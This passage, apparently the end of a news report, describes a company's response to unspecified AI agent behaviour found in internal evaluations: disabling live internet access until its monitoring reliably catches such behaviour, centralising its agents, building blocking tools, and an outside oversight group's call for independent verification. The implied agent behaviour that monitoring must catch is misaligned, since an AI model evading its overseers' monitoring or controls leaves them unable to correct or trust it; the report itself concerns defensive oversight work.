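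In October the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. It also began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems, and built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in its report. Engineers who know which cases a tool must block can design it around them, so a harder test would use cases they haven't seen. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.
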